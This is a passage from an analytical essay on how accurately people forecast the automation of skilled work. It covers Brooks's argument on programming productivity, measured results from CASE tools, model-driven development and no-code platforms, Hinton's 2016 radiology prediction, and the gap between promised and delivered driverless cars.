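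Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential difficulties are working out exactly what the program should do and how its parts fit together. The accidental difficulties come from expressing that design in a programming language and making it run on a real machine. Brooks took the word "accidental" from Aristotle and meant incidental, not unlucky. In a program that handles orders, deciding whether a disputed invoice counts towards a customer's credit limit is essential work, while remembering how COBOL compares two numbers is accidental.

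Suppose the accidental work, which for simplicity we can call coding, takes a share f of the total effort, and a tool makes it free. The remaining effort is 1 − f, so the speed-up is

1 / (1 − f).

Brooks's 1975 book, *The Mythical Man-Month*, allotted a sixth of the schedule to coding. On that estimate, a tool that cut coding time to zero would raise output by only 20%, since 1 / (5/6) = 1.2. If coding took half the effort, the same tool would double output. For a tenfold gain, coding would have to take nine tenths of the effort.

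Real tools shorten coding but don't eliminate it. If coding takes a fraction f of a project's time and a tool makes it k times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1 / (1 − f + f/k). With f = 1/2 and k = 5, that is 1 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 1.67. A salesman could therefore demonstrate a genuine fivefold gain on a small problem with a ready-made design, and the customer could correctly measure a gain of 67% on a whole project.

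Brooks agreed that earlier tools had done much better. Most observers credited high-level languages such as COBOL with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, because programmers had previously spent most of their time on the details of the machine. Anyone who expected 4GLs to repeat that gain was assuming that an equally large share of the remaining work was accidental.

The argument depends on f, which nobody had measured properly. In *"No Silver Bullet" Refined* (1995), Brooks put the accidental share at about half or less, but admitted that this was only an opinion. He added that none of his critics had claimed it was as high as nine tenths.

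One of the better objections came from the computer scientist David Harel, who imagined the same essay appearing in 1952, when its prediction would have been badly wrong. Brooks answered that the essay would have made no sense in 1952, because nobody then could have denied that accidental difficulties took up a major part of the work. This is fair, but it means the argument is about the state of programming at a particular time and has to be checked again when the work changes.

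The formula also holds only if faster coding leaves the rest of the job unchanged, and Brooks's own advice gives a reason to doubt that it does. He thought clients could not specify exactly what they wanted until they had tried a version of it, so he recommended building quick prototypes. A tool that produces a prototype in an afternoon therefore speeds up the essential work too. Nor does the formula limit the gains from a tool that could do the essential work itself. Brooks considered whether AI could do this and expected little from it beyond expert systems that passed on good programmers' advice, which was a reasonable view of the AI of 1986.

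Brooks's forecast held up well. By 1995 one consultant reported a fivefold improvement from workstations and software tools together, and another had not seen any organisation improve tenfold even with every new technique combined. Brooks, the most famous sceptic of the period, had also predicted that the innovations of 1986 would together produce a tenfold gain if people developed and exploited them. He later conceded that this looked too optimistic.

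### Why a brief request is not enough

Charles Rich and Richard Waters reached similar conclusions as AI researchers. They had worked for years on the Programmer's Apprentice, an MIT project to build an intelligent assistant for programmers. In *Automatic Programming* (1988), they listed the myths about systems that would write programs on request, and they explained their reasoning in a later paper, *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992).

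Rich and Waters began with what they called the "cocktail party" description, in which a person who knows only the subject, such as accounting, writes a brief requirement and a system that knows only programming turns it into an efficient program. They thought this was impossible, because a brief requirement works only if the listener knows the subject well enough to fill in what the speaker leaves out.

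Their example was a cash machine. In a simple description, a customer inserts a card, enters a password, chooses an account and selects an amount. This omits what the screens look like, how the bank protects the passwords from its own staff, and what happens if the line to the central computer fails. One can keep adding such details indefinitely. Human programmers manage by making sensible assumptions, asking questions, and revising the program when the customer changes the request after seeing early versions. An automatic system would have to do the same.

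Rich and Waters concluded that the AI of the time could not produce a system that served non-programmers, handled any subject, and worked without human help, so developers had to give up one of the three. A report language for business data, for example, cannot handle other subjects. The Last One covered a wider range of business programs, but its users had to design the program first, which is much of a programmer's work.

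### What the measurements showed

Butler Cox kept a database of its clients' software projects, and by August 1991 Jones could compare 320 that used CASE tools with 507 that reported using none. The study measured output in function points rather than lines of code. Function points count what a program does for its users, such as the inputs it accepts and the reports it produces.

| Tools used | Projects | Function points per person-month, compared with no CASE |
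|---|---|---|
| Any CASE tool | 320 | Nearly 10% fewer |
| Design tools for analysts, without a 4GL | 8 | About 25% fewer |
| Code generators | 30 | About 55% more |

CASE projects overall took nearly 25% more effort in the design stage, and Jones found that front-end tools usually didn't change the time needed to build the program. Code generators did much better, and a 55% productivity gain is roughly what Brooks's formula gives if a tool eliminates 35% of the work. But their real advantage may have been smaller, because companies had not assigned tools to projects at random, and generators work best on screens and reports, which are what function points count.

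Jones also credited 4GLs with productivity gains of up to 60%. The estimate compared 28 projects that used both a 4GL and an analysts' design tool with the eight that used only the design tool. Those eight were about a quarter less productive than projects without CASE. If the 60% is measured from that low base, the gain over an ordinary project is only about 20%.

Tools could also save money by preventing mistakes. The Butler Cox Foundation (1988) had stressed this benefit, citing a survey in which late corrections cost up to 1,000 times as much as early ones. Jones found about 10% fewer errors in CASE projects, and about 35% fewer per function point with code generators, although only 14 of the generator projects reported their errors.

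In one American example, the tools cost a department of 200 about $6,500 per developer per year, and a software specialist earned $50,000. On those figures, the tools had to raise output by about 13% to pay for themselves. Code generators would have done so comfortably. Front-end tools could have done so only by making maintenance cheaper or producing software that suited its users better, and Jones could not measure either effect.

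*The effective use of automated application development tools* (Guinan, Cooprider and Sawyer, 1997) followed more than 100 projects at 15 large North American companies over four years and analysed the 57 that were completed. It found no direct effect of CASE on labour cost per function point or on users' satisfaction. Heavier use of back-end tools was associated with longer delays. This is less encouraging than Jones's result for code generators, but the back-end category also included testing and maintenance tools. Larger projects cost more per function point, so the large size of Jones's code-generator projects probably does not explain their advantage.

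Teams used CASE less once they moved from designing software to building it, even though integrated tools were attractive mainly because they could turn a design into code. Guinan and colleagues concluded that CASE helps teams that already have well-structured methods and adds to the chaos in teams that don't.

The paper's introduction reports a 50% improvement in performance for teams that made heavy use of both CASE and structured methods, but the analysis does not support that figure. For those teams, the use of tools and methods accounted for 51% of the variation in managers' ratings of the projects and 58% of the variation in delays. Neither number measures an improvement, and heavier use went with longer delays. Only 29 projects had data on delays, so chance may have inflated the 58% figure.

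### Tools on the shelf

Many companies bought CASE tools and hardly used them. *How the Learning Curve Affects CASE Tool Adoption* (Kemerer, 1992) cites a study in which, a year after the tools arrived, 70% were unused, 25% were used by only one group each, and 5% were in wide use.

Kemerer thought part of the explanation was that people work more slowly while they learn a new tool, and that managers who expect immediate gains give up too early. Published estimates of how long the slowdown lasts ranged from a month or two to more than two years. One trade publication advised companies to expect half their normal output for six months, normal output for the next six, and 30–50% above normal after that.

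On those figures, a team loses three months of work in the first half-year. It then needs six to ten months at the higher rate to make that up, so it breaks even 18 to 22 months after starting. A manager who judged the tool after one year would see only a loss. A useless tool would also produce a loss in the first year, so a bad start had a likelihood ratio close to one and was no help in deciding whether to continue.

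Kemerer's article proposes ways to measure learning but contains no new measurements. Learning may not have been the whole problem, because in Jones's data tools for programmers still lowered productivity, as they had in an earlier Butler Cox analysis. Jones's clients also complained of weak management commitment, too few specialists to support the tools, and poor links to the languages they already used.

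Worldwide CASE sales almost quadrupled between 1987 and 1990, to about $750 million, but surveys found that organisations used the tools for only a minority of their work. In Jones's survey, 88% of respondents used CASE, on average for 27% of their development work, and 70% of members had received less benefit than they expected. In an American survey, 80% of organisations used CASE, for 10% of the work.

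Suppliers could always point to real successes, but like XCON's savings, these were a poor guide to what the next customer would get. Yorkshire Water believed that a design tool and an application generator had made it six times as productive. A French regional bank cut its maintenance work from 500 hours a month to 100 after adopting a CASE tool and its own system of quality control.

Some forecasters were sceptical before the measurements were available. INPUT's 1985 market research report *Fourth Generation Languages Update*, subtitled "Potential Unrealized", said that the claims for 4GLs were all too familiar to anyone who knew the history of programming languages. The same firm's *Market Analysis* nevertheless forecast growth of 32% a year for the rest of the decade. The two views are compatible, because a market can grow quickly while its products disappoint. The Butler Cox Foundation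 (1988) warned that the predicted advances in CASE might take much longer than many pundits believed, and compared them with the grand theories of office automation based on the first word processors ten years earlier.

### What lasted, and who still wrote the programs

Integrated CASE had largely faded from prominence by the mid-1990s, according to Turkovic, although later makers of visual tools adopted some of its ideas. SQL became the standard language for relational databases, and report writers remained useful for regular business requests.

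Spreadsheets probably did more than any CASE tool to let people work without programmers. Brooks noted in 1986 that people routinely used spreadsheets and simple databases for many jobs that had once required a custom COBOL program. Rich and Waters agreed that spreadsheets had succeeded admirably, but pointed out that maintaining a complicated spreadsheet is very much like maintaining a program, so the users had become programmers for a narrow range of tasks.

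Companies also avoided programming by buying finished software. In 1960, a company that had paid $2 million for a computer could justify another $250,000 for a payroll program that fitted its existing procedures. In the 1980s, the buyer of a $50,000 office machine could not justify that expense, so it bought a standard package and changed its procedures to match. Brooks thought the main cause of this shift was cheap hardware and that the packages themselves had improved only a little, although he later accepted that he had underestimated how far customers could adapt them. Someone studying only the progress of programming tools would have missed the effect of hardware prices.

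There is no sign that the number of programmers fell. Turkovic says that demand for them kept growing, but gives no figures. Kemerer described a shortage of qualified developers in 1992, about a decade after Martin's book. Rich and Waters argued that better tools need not reduce employment, because when software becomes cheaper, people want much more of it and attempt larger systems. If tools raise each programmer's output by half and customers want twice as much software, companies need a third more programmers. Tebbutt had expected something like this in 1981, in the same article that presented a program as the last one a human would ever write.

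## Model-driven development and no-code tools, 2001–2025

Makers of CASE tools had promised to turn diagrams into programs. In 2001 the idea returned with the backing of a much larger organisation, the Object Management Group (OMG), a consortium that sets software industry standards. OMG manages the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a set of diagram types that merged three earlier design methods. According to OMG's *MDA Specifications*, its members voted in late 2001 to base their standards on a plan called Model Driven Architecture (MDA). OMG's *Executive Overview* introduced the plan under the heading "How Systems Will Be Built".

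Companies ran their programs on competing platforms, such as Java servers, Microsoft's .NET and OMG's own CORBA, and moving a program from one to another meant rewriting much of it. OMG intended MDA to let a company describe its business once, in a model not tied to any platform, and then use tools to generate the program for whichever platform it chose. When that platform became obsolete, the company would generate the program again for the next one. Siegel (2001), in *Developing In OMG's Model-Driven Architecture*, called such applications truly "future proof".

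### From a model to code

Suppose a company ships an order only after the customer has paid for it. Siegel's method has three steps.

1. An analyst draws the platform-independent model. It has a box for orders, each with a total and a status, and a box for payments, each with an amount. A line between them means that one order can have several payments. A second diagram shows the status changing from unpaid to paid to shipped.
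2. A tool turns this into a platform-specific model. If the company has chosen Java and a relational database, the order box becomes a Java class and a database table. The line becomes a column in the payments table that holds the number of the order each payment belongs to.
3. The tool writes the Java code, the commands that create the tables and the files that configure the server. Programmers then add whatever the model left out.

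The payment rule goes into the first model as a line of the Object Constraint Language, which is part of UML:

```
context Order::ship()
pre: payments.amount->sum() >= total
```

This says that before anyone ships an order, its payments must add up to at least its total.

Siegel described four levels of automation for the second step. At the first, a person does all the work by hand. At the third, a tool produces a skeleton that people complete, and at the fourth, the tool produces everything. Siegel expected the industry to move quickly towards the third level and then towards the fourth, but conceded that generating code for new algorithms, such as those for financial derivatives, might remain impractical. Like CASE tools, early MDA tools could not fully carry changes in the code back to the model.

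### When a diagram becomes a program

The payment rule fits on one line because it only compares numbers that the model already contains. Collecting the money is harder. Suppose the company's server sends a card company a request to charge the customer and gets no reply. The charge may have gone through, and if it did, trying again would charge the customer twice. A sensible procedure is to wait thirty seconds, check with the card company whether the charge exists, try again only if it doesn't, and alert staff after three failures.

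A UML activity diagram, which is a kind of flowchart, can express this procedure. It needs a timer, a counter, a loop and several branches, all defined exactly, or the tool will generate the wrong code. Nearly every box corresponds to a line or two that a programmer would have typed, and the analyst has to think of the same failures in the same detail, so drawing the diagram is in effect programming. Leaving the procedure out keeps the diagram readable, but then a programmer has to write it by hand.

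Some generators still leave out even more. In *Is there a future for models in the LLM era?*, Calamo, Mecella and Snoeck (2026) worked with the Merlin Prototyper, which uses templates to turn UML diagrams into a working Java application. The application has the right classes, connections and status changes, but none of the business logic. For the company in the example, it would prevent an unpaid order from going straight to shipped, but it could not determine whether an order had been paid for.

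### What engineers did with UML

Petre (2013), in *UML in Practice*, interviewed one professional software engineer at each of 50 companies and asked whether they used UML.

| Current use of UML | Engineers |
|---|---|
| None | 35 |
| Selective and informal, for as long as it helps | 11 |
| Generating code from a finished design | 3 |
| Added afterwards to satisfy a client or manager | 1 |
| Throughout development | 0 |

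Many of the 35 had tried UML for a project or two and found it no better than the methods they already had. Some complained that clients could not understand the diagrams. Others found it too much work to keep a large set of diagrams consistent. The 11 selective users mostly sketched diagrams to think through a problem or explain an idea, and often discarded them afterwards. Two companies had once committed to using UML for everything, but only pockets of use remained.

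Petre found the engineers through contacts, mailing lists and social networks, so the percentages don't describe the whole profession. The sample was probably biased in UML's favour, because engineers with something to say about UML were more likely to volunteer.

A larger study, *Empirical assessment of MDE in industry* (Hutchinson, Whittle and colleagues, 2011), seems to contradict these results. It used questionnaires and interviews to study model-driven engineering, a broader term that also covers models used for testing or analysis. According to LieberLieber's *Modeling Languages in Industry* (2012), 85% of the respondents used UML. But the questionnaire was aimed at people who already had experience of model-driven engineering, so it could not show how common the practice was. "Use" can also mean different degrees of adoption. One of Petre's engineers attended a workshop where a speaker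 from IBM asked who used UML, and about 47 of some 50 people raised their hands. The speaker took this as full adoption, but the engineer guessed that 45 of them only borrowed parts of it now and then.

Hutchinson and colleagues' data are more useful for judging how companies fared with model-driven development. The project's blog, EA-MDE (2010), reported that 66% of respondents thought recording designs in models had raised their productivity, and 61% thought it had made software easier to maintain. These are opinions, mostly from people who had chosen to work this way. Atlee (2012), in *Model-Based Software Engineering*, summarises the conditions associated with success: a real business need, gradual adoption, support from both managers and developers, and a modelling language tailored to a narrow subject. Companies that adopted the approach wholesale because of the claims made for it tended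 to fail.

Whittle, Hutchinson and Rouncefield, three of the same researchers, later surveyed 450 practitioners and conducted 22 interviews for *The State of Practice in Model-Driven Engineering* (2014). They found that most companies seemed to gain 20–30% in productivity, though reports ranged from a 27% loss to an 800% gain. By Brooks's formula, eliminating between a sixth and a quarter of the work would produce a gain of 20–30%. The cost of training and reorganisation could easily cancel it out. One company found that generated code was so hard to read and so inefficient that certifying it for government use cost eight times as much as before.

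Only two of the people interviewed claimed to use MDA itself. The successful companies had mostly designed their own small languages, each for one type of product, sometimes in as little as two weeks. This was nearly the opposite of OMG's plan, which relied on a single general notation for every industry.

Forecasters could have seen early that developers doubted model-driven development. In 2002, the year after the Object Management Group adopted Model-Driven Architecture, BZ Research surveyed 226 developers. Petre reports that about a third used UML and none believed code generated from models was ready for production. Craveiro, in *The State of MDE Adoption*, found that Google searches for model-driven terms were highest around 2004, when the data begin, and then fell sharply. Calamo and colleagues date the peak of industrial adoption to the early 2010s. If both are right, companies were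 still taking up the approach years after public interest had started to fade.

### Why it lasted in cars and aircraft

Model-driven development did best in embedded systems, the computers inside products such as cars, aircraft and medical devices. *Model-Based Engineering for Embedded Systems in Practice* (Marko, Liebel and colleagues, 2014) surveyed 112 people, mainly from large companies in those industries. Most used models, chiefly for simulation, code generation and documentation. It recruited many of them through projects and contacts connected with modelling, so it is better evidence of how people used models than of how many did. *A survey on modeling and model-driven engineering practices* (Akdur, Garousi and Demirörs, 2018) surveyed 627 embedded software engineers in 27 countries. Most used UML, but the next most common answer was a sketch or no formal language.

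Embedded software suits model-driven development. A cruise control, for example, compares the car's speed with the speed the driver has set and adjusts the engine. Control engineers were drawing such systems as block diagrams long before they had tools to turn the diagrams into code. Each block stands for an exact mathematical operation, so the diagram can specify nearly all of the program's behaviour. Engineers can also connect the diagram to a simulated car and find mistakes before anyone builds the real one, which makes the model useful even if they write the final code by hand.

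Manufacturers can also spread the cost over many products. A company that makes many versions of one engine controller can reuse a model and its generator for each. All three of Petre's engineers who generated code worked on embedded software or on product lines, which are families of similar products. Whittle and colleagues describe a printer manufacturer whose software had been delaying new printers. After the company had spent ten years developing its model-driven methods, software was no longer the bottleneck.

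Akdur and colleagues summarise a 2011 survey of 67 people in the car industry, which found that model-driven development could save a lot of money if a company chose its methods well, but could otherwise cost much more than writing the code by hand. Maintenance became easier as long as nobody edited the generated code.

### How no-code platforms work

No-code and low-code platforms offered visual software development to a different group of customers, office workers with small problems to solve. For example, an office manager who wants an application for lending out laptops creates a table with columns for the laptop, the borrower and the return date, and the platform generates a form for entering loans and a page that lists them. The manager then uses ready-made blocks to build a workflow that emails the head of department when someone requests a laptop and marks the laptop as lent if the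 head approves.

Many platforms store these choices as data, and a general program reads them whenever someone opens the application. The supplier has already written the parts that every such application needs, including the login page, the database and the permissions. *LLM Chatbot-Creation Approaches* (2025) describes the same design in chatbot-building tools, where users connect blocks as in a flowchart while the platform manages databases and servers out of sight.

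This works well for forms, approvals and small databases because thousands of office applications differ only in the names of the fields and the order of the steps. The platform's designers can prepare a block for nearly everything a customer will want, but there is probably no block for assigning laptops to next month's bookings with as few clashes as possible. Pattnayak (2025) writes in *Review of Tools for Zero-Code LLM Based Application Development* that platforms such as Mendix and OutSystems struggled with unusual logic unless someone added hand-written code.

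Gartner's *MQ for Enterprise Low Code Application Platforms* (2025) is more favorable. It lists large business systems and the replacement of old ones among the popular uses, and says enterprise platforms can handle any use case if the people specifying it allow for the strengths and weaknesses of low-code tools. This condition greatly limits the claim, because people can meet it by leaving out requirements that the tools handle badly.

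In the blog post *And Get Rid Of Those Pesky Programmers*, software developer Haack (2009) argued that a business analyst who wires together an application has in essence become a programmer. This seems exaggerated for the laptop application, since the manager needs little more skill than a spreadsheet requires. The claim becomes more accurate as the workflow gains exceptions, because somebody has to test them and remember why they are there.

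### Gartner's 70% forecast

In November 2021, Gartner (2021) predicted that 70% of organisations' new applications would use low-code or no-code tools by 2025, compared with less than 25% in 2020. This is a much weaker claim than that most programming would soon disappear.

The share of applications built with low-code tools counts every application equally, whatever its size. For example, a company might build ten applications in a year. Staff make seven of them on a no-code platform, taking one week each, and programmers build the other three, taking 100 person-weeks each. Low-code tools then account for 70% of the applications but only 7 of the 307 person-weeks of work, or about 2%. The surveys of CASE tools showed a similar gap, since most organisations used the tools but only for a minority of their work.

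The word "use" is also loose, since an application could qualify if a low-code tool supplied one part of it. A Microsoft announcement of May 2022 restated the forecast to say that 70% of new applications would be "developed using low code", which suggests that the tools would produce most of each application. The category was broad too, and in a later press release, Gartner (2022), it included software robots that carry out routine office tasks and tools that connect existing programs.

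Gartner's announcement gave no method for the forecast and no definition of a new application. Checking the forecast independently would require a census of the software that organisations built in 2025, including small tools that staff made without telling the IT department. The trade publication CMSWire thought the share would probably go well beyond 70%, but CMSWire and Microsoft both started from Gartner's number, so neither provided an independent forecast.

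Spending figures show that the market was growing. In February 2021, Gartner forecast sales of $13.8 billion for that year, and in December 2022 it forecast $26.9 billion for 2023. These are also Gartner's estimates, and they don't measure what share of applications people build with the tools. The February release said that 41% of employees outside IT customised or built "data or technology solutions", which could include spreadsheets.

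Gartner's 70% forecast looks high compared with another of its publications. In its August 2022 hype cycle for cloud platforms, Gartner placed low-code application platforms less than two years from the "plateau of productivity", the stage that Linden and Fenn had associated with adoption by about 30% of the potential market. The two percentages measure different things, so both could be right, but a rise to 70% of all new applications by 2025 would have been very fast. I treat the forecast as unconfirmed, and even if it came true, it would be nearly useless for predicting how many programmers companies would need.

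### Lock-in and upkeep

The Object Management Group designed Model-Driven Architecture so that companies could change platforms. No-code customers usually give up that freedom in exchange for convenience. Their application exists as settings in one supplier's system. They can often take their data elsewhere, but not the forms and workflows. A customer who wants to leave has to rebuild the application, so the supplier can raise its prices considerably before leaving becomes worthwhile.

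The risk depends on what the customer has built. Replacing the laptop application might take a few days, but an insurer that runs its whole claims process on one platform might need years to replace it. The supplier handles some maintenance, such as security updates to the database and servers, but the customer still has to maintain the business rules. A workflow that only one employee understands is as vulnerable to that person's departure as the expert systems in Gill's survey were.

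### What language models changed

Language models can supply unusual logic that a platform has no block for. Pattnayak writes that a user can now describe a complicated rule in words, which many people find easier than learning a visual programming tool. But similar requests can produce slightly different results, so the application is harder to test than a fixed workflow.

A short description also leaves the kind of gaps that Rich and Waters described. A user who asks for code that charges a card and tries again if the charge fails has not mentioned that the first charge may have succeeded without a reply. A good model may handle this case, but a user who cannot read the code will find it hard to tell whether it did. Prompting a language model also competes directly with the platforms, because it gives the user ordinary code that isn't tied to one supplier. The platforms still have the advantage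 of ready-made logins, databases and permissions.

Models may also have a new use in checking code written by language models. Calamo and colleagues built ARTHUR, in which several language-model agents produce a modern web application from a written description, UML diagrams and the old-fashioned Java program that the Merlin Prototyper generates from the diagrams. Tests derived from the diagrams then check whether the new version still obeys them. The researchers chose eight business cases of increasing complexity and concluded from preliminary results that model-driven engineering was far from obsolete. These tests can catch an agent that breaks a program's structure, but they can't check business rules missing from the diagrams. Calamo and colleagues also found that Google searches for model-driven engineering seemed to be rising in early 2026, for the first time in a decade.

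### Wide use and more programmers

MDA failed as a general way to build software, but related methods became routine in parts of the car and aircraft industries, and no-code platforms found a large market in office applications. Both spread widely within a narrow range of tasks, where a tool's designers could anticipate most of what its users would need. Model-driven development and no-code tools did not go through a bust like the Lisp machine makers did.

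Companies meanwhile kept hiring people to write software. CMSWire cites a Mendix survey in which 57% of IT professionals said the number of staff needed for software development was increasing. Mendix sells a low-code platform as a remedy for staff shortages, so its survey is weak evidence, but employment figures also show growth. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted roughly 500,000 computer programmers and 620,000 software engineers in 2001. In 2022 it counted roughly 130,000 programmers and 1.5 million software developers, its newer name for software engineers. Together the two groups grew by about half, although changes in the bureau's job categories make the comparison approximate.

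The bureau uses the title "programmer" mainly for people who write code to somebody else's design, and Tebbutt had predicted in 1981 that such people would have to change jobs. The number of programmers did fall, but the figures cannot show how much of the fall was due to better tools, because employers also moved some of this work abroad and gave broader titles to people who both designed and coded. A student who avoided software in 2001 because they expected diagrams to replace code soon would have missed two decades of growth in the profession.

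## Deep learning in radiology and driverless cars, 2012–2026

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that medical schools should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Sellers of diagramming tools had given similar career advice, but Hinton had a much better record. His team had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, and deep learning (training neural networks with many layers) had since taken over image recognition. Several companies were meanwhile promising driverless cars by about 2020. These predictions are a better test of forecasters than the Navy's hopes for the perceptron, because by 2016 neural networks clearly worked and the promises had dates.

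### What Hinton said

Hinton said "People should stop training radiologists now" at an event that the podcast Data Skeptic identifies as the 2016 conference Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence. Two other leading AI researchers, Rich Sutton and Yoshua Bengio, were on stage, and the economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, remembers no pushback. Hinton repeated his reasoning to Mukherjee for *AI versus MD* (2017), saying that "in five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists". He then added, "It might be ten years." Later retellings often drop that qualification, as does the version the physician Robert Wachter quotes in *Premature Autopsy*.

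Gans separates Hinton's prediction about reading images, which was within Hinton's expertise, from his advice about training radiologists, which was not. The advice also depended less on when the machines arrived. A student who entered the field in 2016 could expect to work into the 2050s, so the advice would have been good even if the machines had come ten years late, provided they took over the whole job.

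Other prominent people agreed with Hinton. *Will Artificial Intelligence Replace Radiologists?* (2019), by the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz, collected similar statements from 2016, including a prediction in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work. But they were all reacting to the same advances in image recognition, so their agreement added little evidence. Radiologists were less impressed. RSNA's *Evolution of Machine Learning Will Strengthen Radiology* (2016) reported that Keith Dreyer of Massachusetts General Hospital told his colleagues that November that AI would augment their profession, not make it obsolete. Dreyer had an interest in saying so, but he also knew what radiologists' work involved.

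### From the test set to the hospital

Networks became as good as specialists at some narrow tasks. Knowable Magazine reports that some AI tools now interpret images as well as trained radiologists, and sometimes better. By early 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared 1,400 medical devices that use AI, about three quarters of them for radiology.

A network that scores well on a test set can still raise mostly false alarms in a screening clinic, where cancer is rarer than in the test set. Suppose it detects 95% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. On a test set of 500 patients with cancer and 500 without, it raises 475 correct alarms and 50 false ones, so 90% of its alarms are right. Among 10,000 people at a screening clinic, perhaps 100 have cancer. At the same error rates, the network finds 95 of them but also flags 990 healthy people, so only 9% of its alarms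 are right.

Radiologists had already had a similar experience with an older generation of software for finding breast cancer, which US law had encouraged them to buy by providing extra payment for its use. Langlotz cites persuasive evidence that the software had no appreciable effect on their accuracy, and suggests that frequent false alarms may have led them to stop paying attention to it. The software predates the deep learning boom, so its failure is poor evidence about the accuracy of newer networks, but busy doctors may well react to false alarms in the same way.

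The network's accuracy can also fall when it is used at a different hospital. Langlotz wrote that AI tools had won approval based on results from a few institutions, and that nobody knew how well they would work elsewhere. Another hospital may have different scanners, settings and patients, so its images may differ from those the network was trained on. Digit-recognition systems had the same trouble with unfamiliar handwriting in the 1990s.

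The largest gap was in the range of findings the models could detect. Deena Mousa, a writer quoted by Gans, explains that most radiology models look for one condition in one type of image, such as nodules in a chest scan. A radiologist would have to switch between dozens of them to cover even a modest part of a day's work. Langlotz mentions a catalogue of nearly 20,000 terms for disorders and signs that might appear on a scan. Running many narrow tools also produces more false alarms. If 30 independent tools each flag 5% of healthy patients, about 79% of those patients will get at least one false alarm.

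Keeping a doctor in charge solves only part of the problem. Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that if a tool found 95% of lung nodules and radiologists found 90%, the radiologists would still catch some that the tool had missed. But they have to know when to overrule the tool, and in one study, even experienced radiologists read mammograms much less accurately after seeing an incorrect AI prediction.

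Hospitals had legal and financial reasons for caution too. Mousa writes that a company that retrains an approved model has to get it approved again. Insurers hesitate to cover automated diagnosis because one faulty program could harm many more patients than one careless doctor could.

### More radiologists, and better paid

The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years and that the country has a "huge shortage" of them. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota increased its radiology staff by 55% after 2016, to 400, according to *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner's prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete* (Radiology Business).

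Headcounts alone are weak evidence of demand, because the number of training places limits the number of radiologists. Pay and vacancies are more informative. Mousa reports that vacancy rates were at an all-time high in 2025, when training programmes offered a record 1,208 places. Average income was $520,000, over 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by roughly 36% over that decade, so real income rose only about 9%, but there is no sign of falling demand.

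The main reason is that radiologists spend only about a third of their time reading scans. They spend the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching, and deciding which scans to do. Brooks's formula for programming tools also applies here. If AI halved reading time, a radiologist could handle 1 / (1 − 1/3 + 1/6) = 1.2 times as many patients. If it did all the reading, the figure would be 1.5. Demand for scans would then have to grow by half to keep every radiologist busy, which is plausible over a couple of decades if scans also become cheaper.

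In May 2025, Hinton told the New York Times that he had spoken too broadly in his 2016 forecast, had meant only image analysis, and was wrong about the timing but not the direction, according to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*. Limiting the forecast to image analysis fits the reason he gave in 2016, but not his advice to stop training radiologists. In July 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he said he had been "wrong by about a factor of three", partly because he had underestimated how conservative the medical professions are. Taken literally, which he warned against, that factor would move his five-year deadline from 2021 to 2031.

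He was more critical of himself in a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. He said that cheaper readings had led to more scans, and that he had based his idea of the job on a former student who became a radiologist, didn't particularly like people, and only interpreted scans. He still expects AI to end up reading nearly all scans. A forecaster in 2016 could have corrected his narrow idea of the job by spending a day in a radiology department.

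### The promises of driverless cars

Nissan (2013) announced on 27 August that it would have "multiple, commercially-viable Autonomous Drive vehicles by 2020". Nissan later explained that drivers would remain in control and "at the wheel", although the announcement sounds like a promise of driverless cars.

In 2016, Ford and Lyft made five-year forecasts for driverless cars that neither came close to meeting. Ford's press release of 16 August, reprinted in Electrek's *Ford announces plans for fully autonomous cars in high-volume available in 2021* (2016), announced a "high-volume, fully autonomous SAE level 4-capable vehicle" that would carry ride-hailing or ride-sharing customers in 2021. A level 4 car needs no human driver within the area or conditions it is designed for, and Ford's would have no steering wheel or pedals. The following month, Lyft's John Zimmer wrote in *Lyft Co-Founder*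 that driverless fleets "will account for the majority of Lyft rides within 5 years". He also expected private car ownership to all but end in major US cities by 2025.

In March 2018, Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, announced a partnership with Jaguar Land Rover. In their joint announcement, the carmaker said it would build up to 20,000 electric cars for Waymo in the first two years of production, "serving a potential one million trips per day" (Jaguar Land Rover, 2018). The cars were to join Waymo's driverless fleet from 2020. A reader could have questioned these numbers at once, because each car would have to make 50 trips a day, or one every 29 minutes around the clock, with no time set aside for charging or driving empty to the next customer.

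### Why good average driving proves little

Most driving is easy, so a car can do it well and still be unable to cope with rare events. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of unusual event, such as a mattress falling off a lorry or a police officer waving traffic through a red light, and each kind happens once in 10 million miles. One of them would then happen about every 10,000 miles. A car that failed at all of them but was otherwise perfect would drive 99.99% of its miles without trouble, but at the distance a typical American drives, it would fail about every nine months.

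Fixing one of these failures would remove only a thousandth of the total. The car also could not easily learn from experience, because a test fleet that drives a million miles a year would meet each kind of event about once a decade. Engineers can stage rare events on a track or in a simulator, but they have to think of the events first, much as knowledge engineers had to think of the cases their rules would cover.

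It is just as hard to prove that a car is safe. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven. If deaths occur at random at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is

e^(−rn),

which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. A driverless fleet would therefore have to cover about 250 million miles without a death before anyone could be 95% confident, from deaths alone, that it was safer than the average human driver. Ford had about 30 test cars in 2016 and planned to triple the number the next year. If 90 cars had each driven 50,000 miles a year, they would have needed more than fifty years. Less serious crashes are more common and give useful evidence sooner, but even so, a forecaster with Ford's press release and a calculator had good reason to doubt 2021.

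### Waymo in 2026

Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, or about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data cited in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). This was a record for the state and 50% more than a year earlier. National totals are less certain because Waymo does not publish the size of its fleets. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) raises the possibility of 4 million trips a month, or about 130,000 a day, still far below the million a day that Waymo and Jaguar had talked about.

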